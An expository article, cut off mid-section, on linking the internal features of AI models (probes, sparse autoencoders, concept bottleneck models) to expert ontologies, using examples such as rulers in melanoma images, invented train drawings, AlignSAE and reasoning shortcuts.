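# Linking what AI models learn to the entities and definitions that experts use

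## How an internal representation can stand for something in the world

Some AI models for specialists take in protein sequences, genomes, X-rays, skin photographs or hospital records and predict things like what a protein does or whether a patient has a certain disease. Many are foundation models, which learn from a broad mass of data and which other people then reuse for narrower tasks. During training, these models form internal concepts that have no names. Biologists and doctors keep many named concepts in databases and formal vocabularies with agreed definitions. Research on linking the two aims to let specialists see what a model has learned, check it, and perhaps act on it.

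### What the model computes

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies and adds, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for an input is the network's internal representation of that input, also called an "embedding" or "activation". A photograph of a mole might become a thousand unlabelled numbers. Labelling them would be hard, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it assigns them to a larger set of directions in the space of possible vectors.

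A feature is a direction in that space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Roughly, the further a photograph's vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature is, and above some threshold the feature "fires".

Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict that property from a model's internal representations. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Liétard and colleagues used this method to try to predict GPS coordinates from language models' representations of cities and countries. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

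A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool for researchers who do not know in advance what they will find. It is a second network, and it rewrites the first network's representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the representation *x* by a table of learned weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Out comes a longer list *h*, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the extra length: a dictionary with more entries than *x* has numbers gives the encoder a richer choice, so that a small subset of entries can suffice for any one input. The decoder then goes the other way. It multiplies each feature's direction by its number in *h* and adds everything up to get *x̂*, an approximate copy of *x*. Training adjusts encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

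$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the copy fits. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the method to networks that solve physics equations, points out that without this term the encoder could set every number in *h* to zero. The second term penalizes every active feature by adding up the numbers in *h*, multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers choose.

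In a toy example of the sparsity penalty, the representation is just two numbers, (2, 1), and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.89, 0.45). Two units of the first direction plus one of the second rebuild the representation, and so do 2.24 units of the third alone, apart from rounding. The penalty grows with the total number of units, which is 3 for the first combination and 2.24 for the second, so training settles on the single feature. (The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and using fewer units.) Without the penalty, nothing would favour one combination over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that decompositions of this kind generally have many equivalent solutions until sparsity narrows them down. It also warns that setting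 λ too low mixes features together and setting it too high discards information.

So the features depend on both the network and a setting that a person picked. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them "highly monosemantic", meaning that each has a single meaning, while *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* says only that they often correspond to concepts a person can interpret. The second claim is weaker and therefore a safer starting point.

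### What the experts have

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain, with their definitions and the relations between them. The Gene Ontology covers what gene products do, and SNOMED CT covers clinical medicine. Each entry has an identifier, a code that stays the same when the wording changes. For example, GO:0005524 is the Gene Ontology's identifier for "ATP binding", the ability to bind the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The ontology places this entry under broader kinds of binding.

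Annotations attach such terms to particular items. For instance, an annotation may record that a certain protein binds ATP, or that a certain stretch of the protein does the binding. It may be based on an experiment, a curator's reading of the literature, or a computational prediction from similar proteins. A missing annotation is harder to interpret, since the protein may not bind ATP or nobody may have checked.

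### From feature to decision

Four links connect a direction in a network to a doctor's decision to cut out tissue: from feature to label, from label to entity, from entity to actionable definition, and from definition to decision. A good example is melanoma, which begins in the cells that make skin pigment and causes most deaths from skin cancer.

A researcher might name a feature "melanoma" because it activates on photographs with that label. The name may be too broad or too narrow, or the match may be a coincidence in that set of photographs.

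The label is a word that someone attached to a picture, while the entity is a growth in a patient's skin. For melanoma, the accepted standard is a pathologist's judgement of stained tissue under a microscope. *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images* notes, citing earlier work, that pathologists' diagnoses of such growths are neither accurate nor reproducible. A feature that matched the labels perfectly would therefore also match the pathologists' mistakes.

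An actionable definition is one that a specialist can apply by observation or measurement and that bears on a decision. "A cancer of the pigment cells" correctly defines melanoma but is of little help to someone examining a mole. The ABCD criteria, which DermNet's *artificial intelligence* page describes as a screening aid for non-experts, can be checked by eye and with a ruler: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, and a diameter over 6 mm. But a definition can be easy to use and still fit the entity loosely. A 4 mm melanoma does not meet the diameter criterion, and a large, irregular but harmless mole may meet all four.

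Even a good definition is useful only if it leads to better decisions. This last step fails if a dermatologist would have taken a biopsy anyway, or if using a threshold that suits one clinic would send half of another clinic's patients to surgery.

A good score can hide a problem in the first link more easily than in the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 skin images show melanoma, and a feature fires on 90 of those and on 10 of the rest. Its precision, the share of its firings that are right, is 90%, and so is its recall, the share of melanomas it catches. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 0.9. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores above a randomly chosen harmless image, is 0.94 if the feature is simply on or off and ties count half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect feature would give 1. With scores this high, a researcher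 might understandably label the feature "melanoma" without investigating further.

Now suppose that doctors placed a small ruler beside each lesion that worried them, which included 90 of the melanomas and 10 of the harmless moles. A feature that detects rulers and does not respond to cancer would produce the same counts. It would score a perfect 1.0 against the label "ruler", but nobody can compute that score unless someone has labeled the rulers, and people building an ontology of diseases have no reason to include them.

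Rulers appear in real data. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists them among the defects of a public collection of skin images, where they are used to show the size of the lesion. *CAMEO* (2026) used a method that highlights the regions of an image behind a prediction, and found that it repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. That alone is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the ruler, since the paper attributes the highlighting to the method's bias toward sharp edges. An earlier result that *CAMEO* cites is more worrying. Classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the images, leaving rulers, ink markings, hair and the borders of the frame.

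### The grounding problem

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "grounding" for whatever makes an internal representation or a label be about a particular thing in the world. They have long argued over what grounding requires, such as what would make a model's feature represent melanoma rather than rulers or nothing at all.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the classic statement of the problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every word leads only to more words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might be able to decipher it, but someone with no first language would have nothing to start from. Harnad thought that a computer program that only manipulates symbols was in the second position. People can interpret its symbols,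 but the meaning is then in their heads rather than in the program.

Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses. A system that has learned from experience to pick out horses and stripes can then acquire "zebra" from a description that combines "horse" and "stripes", and the new symbol inherits the grounding of its parts. In principle, a person who had never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one. A good ontology entry does something very close to this for a specialist, and it also depends on someone being able to recognise what the most basic terms refer to. Harnad's later paper *Language Writ Large* (2024) keeps this distinction between direct grounding through the senses and indirect grounding through words.

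Modern networks compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the worry still applies. A language model that learns only from text seems to connect numbers only to other numbers, which they call "a carousel of numbers". They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", two of which matter here. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents. Epistemic grounding connects it to an entry in a knowledge base, as in MYCIN, an early expert system that looked up medical rules and facts to diagnose blood infections. Tying a feature to a SNOMED CT code is epistemic grounding, and on their argument this leaves the question open, because the entries in the knowledge base also need a connection to the world. The code helps to the extent that people who examined patients vouch for it.

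There are three main answers to the question of where the connection comes from.

One answer is that a model's representations stand for things in the world if the relations among the representations mirror the relations among the things. Perhaps that is enough, and there is good evidence of such mirroring in some cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use for colour. The model then produced good codes for colour words outside those pairs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière, following a long tradition, do not think mirroring is enough. Mappings that preserve some structure are trivially easy to find between almost any two sets of things, so a match of patterns cannot by itself settle which set a representation is about.

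Another answer is that a representation stands for something because of its causal history. On a view that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, the name "Paris" is about Paris because of how people have used it, and inspecting a speaker's mind would not reveal this. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this view to AI. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) extend it to language models, arguing that the text these models learn from has a natural history that leads back to the world, and that this may be enough for their words to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people can think and talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because the word reached them through a chain of other people.

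History alone does not easily explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but never misrepresents it. The third answer therefore adds use in a task. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, final published version) requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world and that a process of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. A state with this function can fail to perform it, and so can misrepresent. For chatbots, the paper points to the stage of training in which people reward factually accurate answers, since success at that stage depends on facts about the world.

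Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this theory gained its credibility from animal cases. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector misfires, whereas a chatbot is judged only by human raters and is connected to the world only through them. An indirect connection may still work perfectly well for specialists, provided it is reliable. A skin classifier, for example, is connected to disease through pathologists, so it also picks up their errors.

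The ruler is a harder case for the theory than the objection is. A ruler feature carries information about rulers, but it also carries information about cancer, because doctors put rulers where they suspect cancer. Training kept the feature because that information helped to predict the label. Both of the theory's conditions therefore seem to hold for rulers and for cancer, so a specialist has to run a test to find out which one the feature tracks. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly say that any future theory of meaning for neural networks should separate real content from mere correlation, explain error, and help to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on an internal state. They also raise the possibility that the content of these states does not match human concepts at all, in which case no label in any ontology would be right.

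### Three ways to make the link

In practice researchers link a model to a vocabulary in one of three ways.

Researchers can start with a term that experts use and train a probe to predict the experts' labels from the model's internal representation. This works only for terms that experts have already applied to many examples, and there is always a risk that the probe will find information the model doesn't use.

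Researchers can also discover features first, using a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, and then match them to terms. This can produce unexpected findings, but 10,000 features and 1,000 terms make ten million possible pairs, and some will fit well by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses an existing statistical procedure to limit the share of such false discoveries.

Researchers can also build experts' terms into the model from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, scores findings that experts have named and computes every prediction from those scores. But the network can still learn the wrong meaning for a term while reaching correct answers, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

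### Four levels of test

Whichever way the link came about, the evidence for it comes in four strengths, and the ruler feature would fare differently at each.

An association test checks whether a feature is active where the expert's term applies and inactive elsewhere. F1 and AUROC measure this, and the ruler feature passes with a score of 0.9.

In an intervention test, researchers change either a feature inside the network or the thing it supposedly stands for, then check whether the effect is what they would expect if the feature's label were correct. For example, if they erase the rulers from the 90 melanoma images, a melanoma feature should stay active and a ruler feature should become inactive.

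Nauta and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, ran a test of this sort on coloured calibration patches, which appeared only in harmless images in their dataset. When they inserted a patch next to a malignant lesion, the classifier's answer could flip to benign. *S²COPE* (2026) measured the same weakness in a different system. Its method for discovering concepts produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without being given names for such artifacts. Among malignant images that the system had classified correctly, inserting a patch caused an error in 74.9% of cases. The rate fell to 59.9% after the researchers filtered patch images out of the training data and retrained the final classifier, so most of the problem remained even though its source had been correctly identified.

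An intervention cannot always change one feature without affecting another. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that an artifact can overlap the part of the image that matters, so covering the artifact also hides that part. It adds that a model may entangle the colours of a melanoma with natural variation in skin tone.

A third test is prediction on new data, preferably from a place with different practices. In a clinic that lays a ruler beside every lesion, the ruler feature would fire on all 1,000 images. Recall would rise to 1, precision would drop to 0.1, and F1 would fall to 0.18. Whole classifiers have shown comparable drops. *What is AI?*, a 2020 review of AI in dermatology, describes a network trained on nearly 20,000 images of skin lesions, with a reported AUROC of 0.91. When other researchers tested it on 100 lesions from a collection new to the network, it classified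 29 correctly. The two figures measure different things, but the reviewers concluded that the AUROC on the new images must have been far lower. A failure like this shows that something in the model depended on where the images came from, but researchers also need the intervention to find out what it was.

The last test is how the named feature affects an expert's decisions. Researchers show dermatologists the same cases with and without the feature, count how often their decisions change, and use biopsy results to check whether the changes were improvements. A misnamed feature could do harm. For example, a feature named "melanoma" might actually respond to rulers. If a doctor who suspects melanoma photographs the lesion with a ruler beside it, the screen shows "melanoma". This looks like a second opinion, but the feature responded to a ruler that she used because she already suspected melanoma.

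## Controlled tests with a complete ontology: drawn trains and invented biographies

A feature that detects rulers can be mistaken for one that detects melanoma when nobody has labelled the rulers. Some researchers therefore test their methods in small invented worlds, where they decide what exists, write every definition and label every example. This makes it easy to spot a wrong link between a feature and a definition, and a method that fails in such a world is unlikely to work on hospital records.

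### From a drawing to a justification

*Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) uses simple drawings of trains on top of fragments of photographs. The wagons vary in number, size and contents. A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car, and one with other shapes is a freight wagon. A freight train has at least two freight wagons. A long train has at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length. A long freight train meets both definitions, and a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

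The researchers trained three image networks, one for each train type (A, B and C). Each network learned from 25,000 drawings labelled only by whether they showed that network's type, and each classified about 99% of new drawings correctly. The labels contained nothing about freight wagons or long trains.

To find out whether the networks had formed such concepts anyway, the researchers trained a probe, called a "mapping network", for each ontology concept. Each probe had either one neuron or 16 and learned from 800 labelled drawings. Training the probes did not change the main network.

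Suppose network B classifies a drawing as type B, correctly. The ontology alone leaves two possible reasons, since the train could be a passenger train or a long freight train. So the researchers pass the network's activations for that drawing to three mapping networks. The answers are no for "passenger train", yes for "long train" and yes for "freight train". A reasoner, which is a program that derives what follows logically from a set of statements, then looks for a smallest set of statements that implies "type B". It finds these four:

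1. This train is a long train.
2. This train is a freight train.
3. A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
4. A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.

The first two come from the mapping networks and the last two from the ontology. This set is a justification because the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is removed. The reasoner leaves out the fact that the train is not a passenger train because the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

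The three mapping networks in this example were right 94% to 97% of the time. Across twelve pairs of network and concept, accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 99.4%. Most mapping networks needed few of the roughly 10,500 available activations. For "war train", a search procedure cut the inputs from 10,480 to four, and accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%.

A network has so many activations that a probe might find almost any concept in them. The researchers checked this by training probes for eleven concepts on all three networks. Concepts relevant to a network's task were generally the easiest to read from its activations. Open-roofed cars, which are irrelevant to all three tasks, could not be read from any of the networks. A successful probe is therefore some evidence that the main network's training favoured the concept, but weaker evidence that the concept belongs to the definition of the task.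 "Long train" was readable from network C, although the definition of type C does not depend on it, because most type C trains in the drawings happened to be long. The researchers could detect this instance of the ruler problem because they had labelled everything.

They also ran an intervention test, sliding a grey square across each drawing and watching how the mapping network's output changed. When the square covered the only passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" dropped. In a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both. The researchers judged by eye that they could make sense of the result in 94% of the images, which is encouraging, though they were judging their own method.

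Finally, they asked for justifications for 1,000 drawings per network:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These results are good partly because the justifications are short. If each concept is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a justification that needs two concepts is right about 90% of the time, and one that needs ten is right about 60% of the time.

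"Correct" also has a narrow meaning here. A justification counts as correct if the mapping networks were right about every concept in it, whether or not the main network used those concepts to reach its answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its answer, and compare them to the reasons people sometimes work out for a choice only when asked. A specialist could use such a justification to check whether an answer is consistent with the ontology, but not to find out whether the network will behave well on an unusual case.

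A later method comes closer to answering that second question. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite change what a network perceives about a chosen concept and observe how it responds. This could test, for instance, whether network B would still output "type B" if it perceived no freight wagons. Probe performance depends heavily on which layer is probed, and *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) offers a way to choose the layer automatically. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), by the same three researchers, studies how the data affects probe performance.

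### Earlier work with general-purpose vocabularies

Before and around the same time, researchers tried to connect image classifiers to large existing vocabularies, with less control over what the vocabularies contained.

One line of work used description logic, the family of formal languages behind the web's standard for ontologies. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017) used DL-Learner, a program that takes two groups of examples and searches for a short description that fits everything in the first group and nothing in the second. Given two groups of drawn trains from an older puzzle, DL-Learner finds "has a car that is closed and short".

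Sarker and colleagues gave the program three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, a list of the objects in each, and SUMO, an ontology of about 25,000 general terms. Some of the descriptions it found, such as "contains a building", came from the object lists. Others, such as "contains a transitway", used terms that were in none of the lists. The program could use "transitway" because SUMO classifies roads as transitways. This is an advantage of an ontology, since one general term can replace a long list of particular ones. But the experiment did not involve a neural network. The researchers used the dataset's own scene labels in place of a network's outputs, and their method would in any case describe only a network's inputs and outputs, not its internal representations.

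In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu examined the units inside three networks that classify photographs of places. They used images in which people had marked the pixels that show each object. They extended these labels with WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and records which concepts are kinds of others. For example, a region labelled "dog" could also be labelled "animal". This expanded the 672 labels to 1,177 concepts. They then measured how much each unit's active region overlapped the region of each concept.

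The best label for a unit depended on the measure of overlap. One unit's top concept was "house" under a measure that penalises activity outside the concept's region, but "bandstand" under a measure that counts only how much of the concept's region the unit covers. The unit responds to several kinds of building, so neither label is wrong, but either one alone would make the unit look simpler than it is.

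Massidda and Bacciu also found 27 units in one network that matched six clothing concepts and switched them all off. Accuracy fell most for clothing shops, by 8 percentage points, followed by gift shops and dressing rooms, and barely changed for most other places. As a comparison, they switched off only the units that matched "jersey", and the damage was smaller and less focused. Switching off 27 unrelated units would have been a fairer comparison, because the "jersey" units were only some of the same 27.

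### A reserved feature for each relation

Mapping networks are used to find concepts wherever a network has stored them. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves a place for each concept in advance. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, which may split one concept among many features, and uses labels to tie particular features to particular entries in an ontology. ProtSAE applies a related form of guidance to protein models.

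Their invented world consists of 1,000 people, each with a made-up biography of six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. These six kinds of fact are the ontology. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them, and then froze it. The autoencoder takes GPT-2's internal representation at the end of a question. Its dictionary has 10,000 free features, which can represent anything, and six "slots", one for each kind of fact.

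The training loss adds three terms to the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, 𝓛_SAE:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$$

The researchers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*.

The alignment term, 𝓛_align, ties each relation to its slot. It converts the six slot activations into probabilities that add up to 1 and penalises a low probability for the correct relation. Suppose that on a question about someone's birth city, the birth-city slot has activation 4, the work-city slot has 2 and the rest have 0. The probability for birth city is about 0.83, and the penalty is 0.19. If all six slots were equally active, the probability would be one in six and the penalty 1.79.

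The separation term, 𝓛_sep, penalises a slot and a free feature that rise and fall together. Without it, the free features could carry the same information as the slot, and changing the slot might have little effect.

The answer term, 𝓛_ans, trains a small extra network to predict the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer from the activation of the correct slot. Yang and colleagues claim that this guarantees that each slot predicts the actual answer and not only the kind of answer, but their own figures make this doubtful. After training, this part of the loss was still about 3.4, equivalent to choosing among roughly 30 equally likely tokens. The slot seems to determine the kind of answer, such as a city, while the language model supplies most of the information about which city.

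For the first 100 passes through the data, the autoencoder learns to rebuild representations without labels. For the remaining 500, it also trains with the labelled terms.

The association test measures how often the most active slot is the right one. In GPT-2's first layer, it was right 24% of the time, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. At layer 6, in the middle of the network, it was right every time. The researchers also tested the autoencoder on phrasings left out of its training. For example, it might train on "Where did she go to college?" and be tested on "What is her alma mater?". On these new phrasings, the right slot was the most active 91% of the time. The researchers also tried more indirect questions, but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 often could not answer them.

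An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features, while AlignSAE used about one. Part of this difference comes from how the features were counted, because AlignSAE's count covers only the six slots and so could never exceed six.

### Swapping one relation for another

A stronger test is to change the slot and see how GPT-2's answer changes. Each slot has a direction in GPT-2's representation space. The researchers took a question about one relation, added a multiple of another slot's direction to the representation, and let GPT-2 continue. When they asked for one person's date of birth and added the university slot's direction, GPT-2 answered "Wesleyan University" instead of "24, March, 1964". They counted the swap as a success only if the new answer was true of the same person.

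At layer 6, with the direction added at strength 2, about 85% of swaps succeeded. (The paper's abstract gives 94.8%, but its results table gives 84.7%, which fits its count of 154 failures in 1,000 examples.) The rate was 54% at strength 1 and 23% at strength 10, so the control works within a fairly narrow range of strengths. In three-quarters of the failures at strength 2, GPT-2 gave the right sort of answer but the wrong fact. For example, when asked about one man's college with the slot for his major boosted, it answered "Geography", but he had studied physical therapy.

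To find out what each part of the loss contributed, Yang and colleagues removed the new terms one at a time:

| Training | Right slot on new phrasings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without separation | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% |

The last two rows show that neither test can replace the other, which matters for anyone who wants to rely on a named feature. Without the separation term, the slots did fairly well on the association test, but changing them had almost no useful effect. Without the answer term, the slots matched the relations no better than chance, yet most swaps still worked, though they needed a strength of 100 instead of 2. This second result is hard to explain, since the alignment term was still there to tie slots to relations.

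The gap is wider in the two-step task, whose ontology has 20 relations, such as "mentor of" and "friend of", among 60 invented people. For the question "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", GPT-2 must first name Avery's report, Dominic, and then Dominic's friend, Gerald. The right slot was the most active one at both steps in 100% of cases. But even at the best strength, only 7.86% of swaps worked, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The labels helped, but not enough to make steering practical.

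Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 computes the final answer from information at many earlier positions in the text, so that changing one position in one layer cannot redirect it. This seems plausible. The questions also name both relations, which may make it easy for a slot to indicate which relation the question is about without contributing much to the answer. Similarly, during training, the relations became readable from the representation well before GPT-2 could answer new two-step questions.

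The researchers also tried 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of real facts about topics such as films, places and people. The right slot ranked first on 98.7% of the training questions and 75.7% of new ones, compared with about 1% for guessing. Two of the weakest relations had only four and six examples. This experiment measured how well the slots matched the relations and how well the autoencoder rebuilt the representation, but did not include swaps.

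AlignSAE is more useful for controlling GPT-2 than for describing how it works. Yang and colleagues note that the neat match between slots and relations results from the training and does not necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises its knowledge. If a specialist wants to know which concepts a model uses by itself, the choice of reserved slots partly determines the answer.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

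Both methods require labels for every concept, and expert labels are expensive. An alternative is to give a network only the rules and the final answers, and let it work out the concepts for itself. In these systems, called neuro-symbolic, a network predicts the concepts from the input, and fixed logical rules compute the answer from them. The concepts can be wrong even if the rules and every answer are right.

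The smallest example has two concepts, A and B, each either true (1) or false (0). The rule is A XOR B, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. Now suppose the network gets both concepts backwards:

| True A | True B | Network's A | Network's B | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

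The model has learned a reasoning shortcut that gets every answer right using concepts that are all wrong. More examples would not help, because the table already covers every possible case.

To be right every time, the network has to map each of the four true combinations to a pair with the same XOR. Two pairs qualify in each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get a perfect score, only one of which is intended.

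Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But if someone reuses its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

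Each of the four causes suggests a remedy, and the XOR example shows how much each one helps.

Labelling A in one of the four combinations cuts the 16 possibilities to 8. Labelling A in all four leaves only the intended one, because if A and the answer are both right, B must be right too. B therefore needs no labels. Labelling only some concepts can save money on expert time, provided that people can work out which ones to label.

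If the network must handle each concept separately, predicting A from one picture and B from another, it can no longer mix them up. It can only get both right or both backwards, and a single label for A shows which.

If the network must also compute A AND B as a second task, it can no longer learn both concepts backwards, because it would then answer true when both are false. It could still swap A and B, since that doesn't change the result of either rule.

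If the concepts must contain enough information to redraw the input, no solution can merge two combinations into one. Four solutions remain, including the backwards one, which contains exactly as much information as the intended one.

If none of these is available, the network has no way to determine whether A is true or whether it has A backwards, so it should at least give each possibility a probability of one half. Many systems cannot do this. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken et al., 2025) examines systems that assign each concept an independent probability. If A is true with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, the probability that exactly one is true is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. When *p* and *q* are both one half, this is also one half, even if exactly one concept is certain to be true. It reaches 1 only if one concept has probability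 1 and the other has probability 0. Training therefore pushes the network to be completely confident in one reading, although nothing in the data favours that reading over its opposite.

One way around this is to train several networks that agree on the answers but disagree as much as possible about the concepts. In the XOR case, one network might learn the concepts correctly and another might learn them backwards. An expert could use their disagreement to see where labels are needed.

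The problem gets harder when the network has to learn the rules too, as it does in most concept bottleneck models. It could then get A backwards, keep B right, and learn "both or neither" in place of XOR, again with perfect answers. Samuele Bortolotti, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, work out conditions under which training recovers both the concepts and the rules. In their experiments existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined. (Concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not cover, is a separate problem.)

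### Vocabularies with gaps and disagreements

These experiments give good evidence that a method can fail, but weaker evidence that it will succeed outside the invented world, because real ontologies can be wrong as well as the model.

For network B, the reasoner found no justification for 3% of the drawings. Either a mapping network had made a mistake or the researchers had chosen the wrong concepts to look for, and they could check which. With a medical ontology, such a failure could also mean that the ontology lacks a rule. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hope that their method might one day help to find these gaps, but their experiments did not test whether it can distinguish a missing rule from an ordinary prediction error, which it would need to do.

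Sarker and colleagues found both incomplete labels and debatable categories in a handful of photographs. DL-Learner distinguished market scenes from other scenes by the presence of a "sentient agent", since all the market pictures had people in them. One warehouse picture also showed a man driving a forklift, but its object list left him out. The description was false and fitted the data only because the labels were incomplete. In another test, "contains no furniture" failed to separate warehouses from workrooms, because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. With an ontology that did, the same pictures would have produced a different explanation.

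Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, compare model and ontology from the other direction, by grouping a model's representations of familiar classes into a hierarchy and then checking it against an existing one. A biologist would separate a frog from a cat, a dog and a horse, but a model might group the same animals by the backgrounds they usually appear against in photographs. For a biologist, the model's grouping is clearly worse. In a field where experts still disagree about the categories, a mismatch would not show whether the model or the ontology needed correcting.

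*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can find only concepts that people have already defined precisely enough to label. AlignSAE has the same limit. Its six slots compete, and every training question belongs to one of them, so the method never learns to recognise a question that fits none. Results also depend on which labelled examples researchers use. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of three factors that the field commonly overlooks, along with how learnable the concepts are and what people can take in.

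Yang and colleagues are optimistic about moving to real ontologies because they consider concepts in biomedicine, finance and law "deterministic and well-defined". That is true of the identifiers but less true of the cases that experts file under them, as pathologists' disagreements over skin growths show.

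## Knee X-rays: predictions that pass through named clinical findings

Radiologists grade a worn knee by looking for a few named findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Knees are a good place to try linking a network to experts' terms on real patients, because the vocabulary is small and radiologists have already applied it to tens of thousands of X-rays. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these findings from the image, then uses only those predictions to predict the grade.

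### How radiologists grade a knee

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage that cushions a joint. Cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, so radiologists look at how close together the bones are and how the bone has reacted. Most use the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957. Alarcón Perico, Camacho Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, give the usual criteria:

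| Grade | Joint space | Bone spurs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not narrowed | None | None |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing | Possible | |
| 2 | Possible narrowing | Definite | |
| 3 | Definite narrowing | Moderate | Some sclerosis (denser bone), possible deformity |
| 4 | Marked narrowing | Large | Severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

This definition is actionable because a radiologist can apply it by looking at the X-ray and doctors use the grade to guide treatment. *Association of Knee Osteoarthritis Treatment Types, Patient Characteristics, and Medical History* reports that patients in its registry with grade 2 knees later had knee replacements at a rate 85% lower than patients with grade 4 knees. Some of that gap may exist because surgeons consider the grade when deciding whether to operate. The grade is a weaker guide to how well a knee works. In *Demographic characteristics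 and clinical-radiological correlation in patients*, Munhoz, da Silva and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between X-ray severity and loss of function among candidates for surgery.

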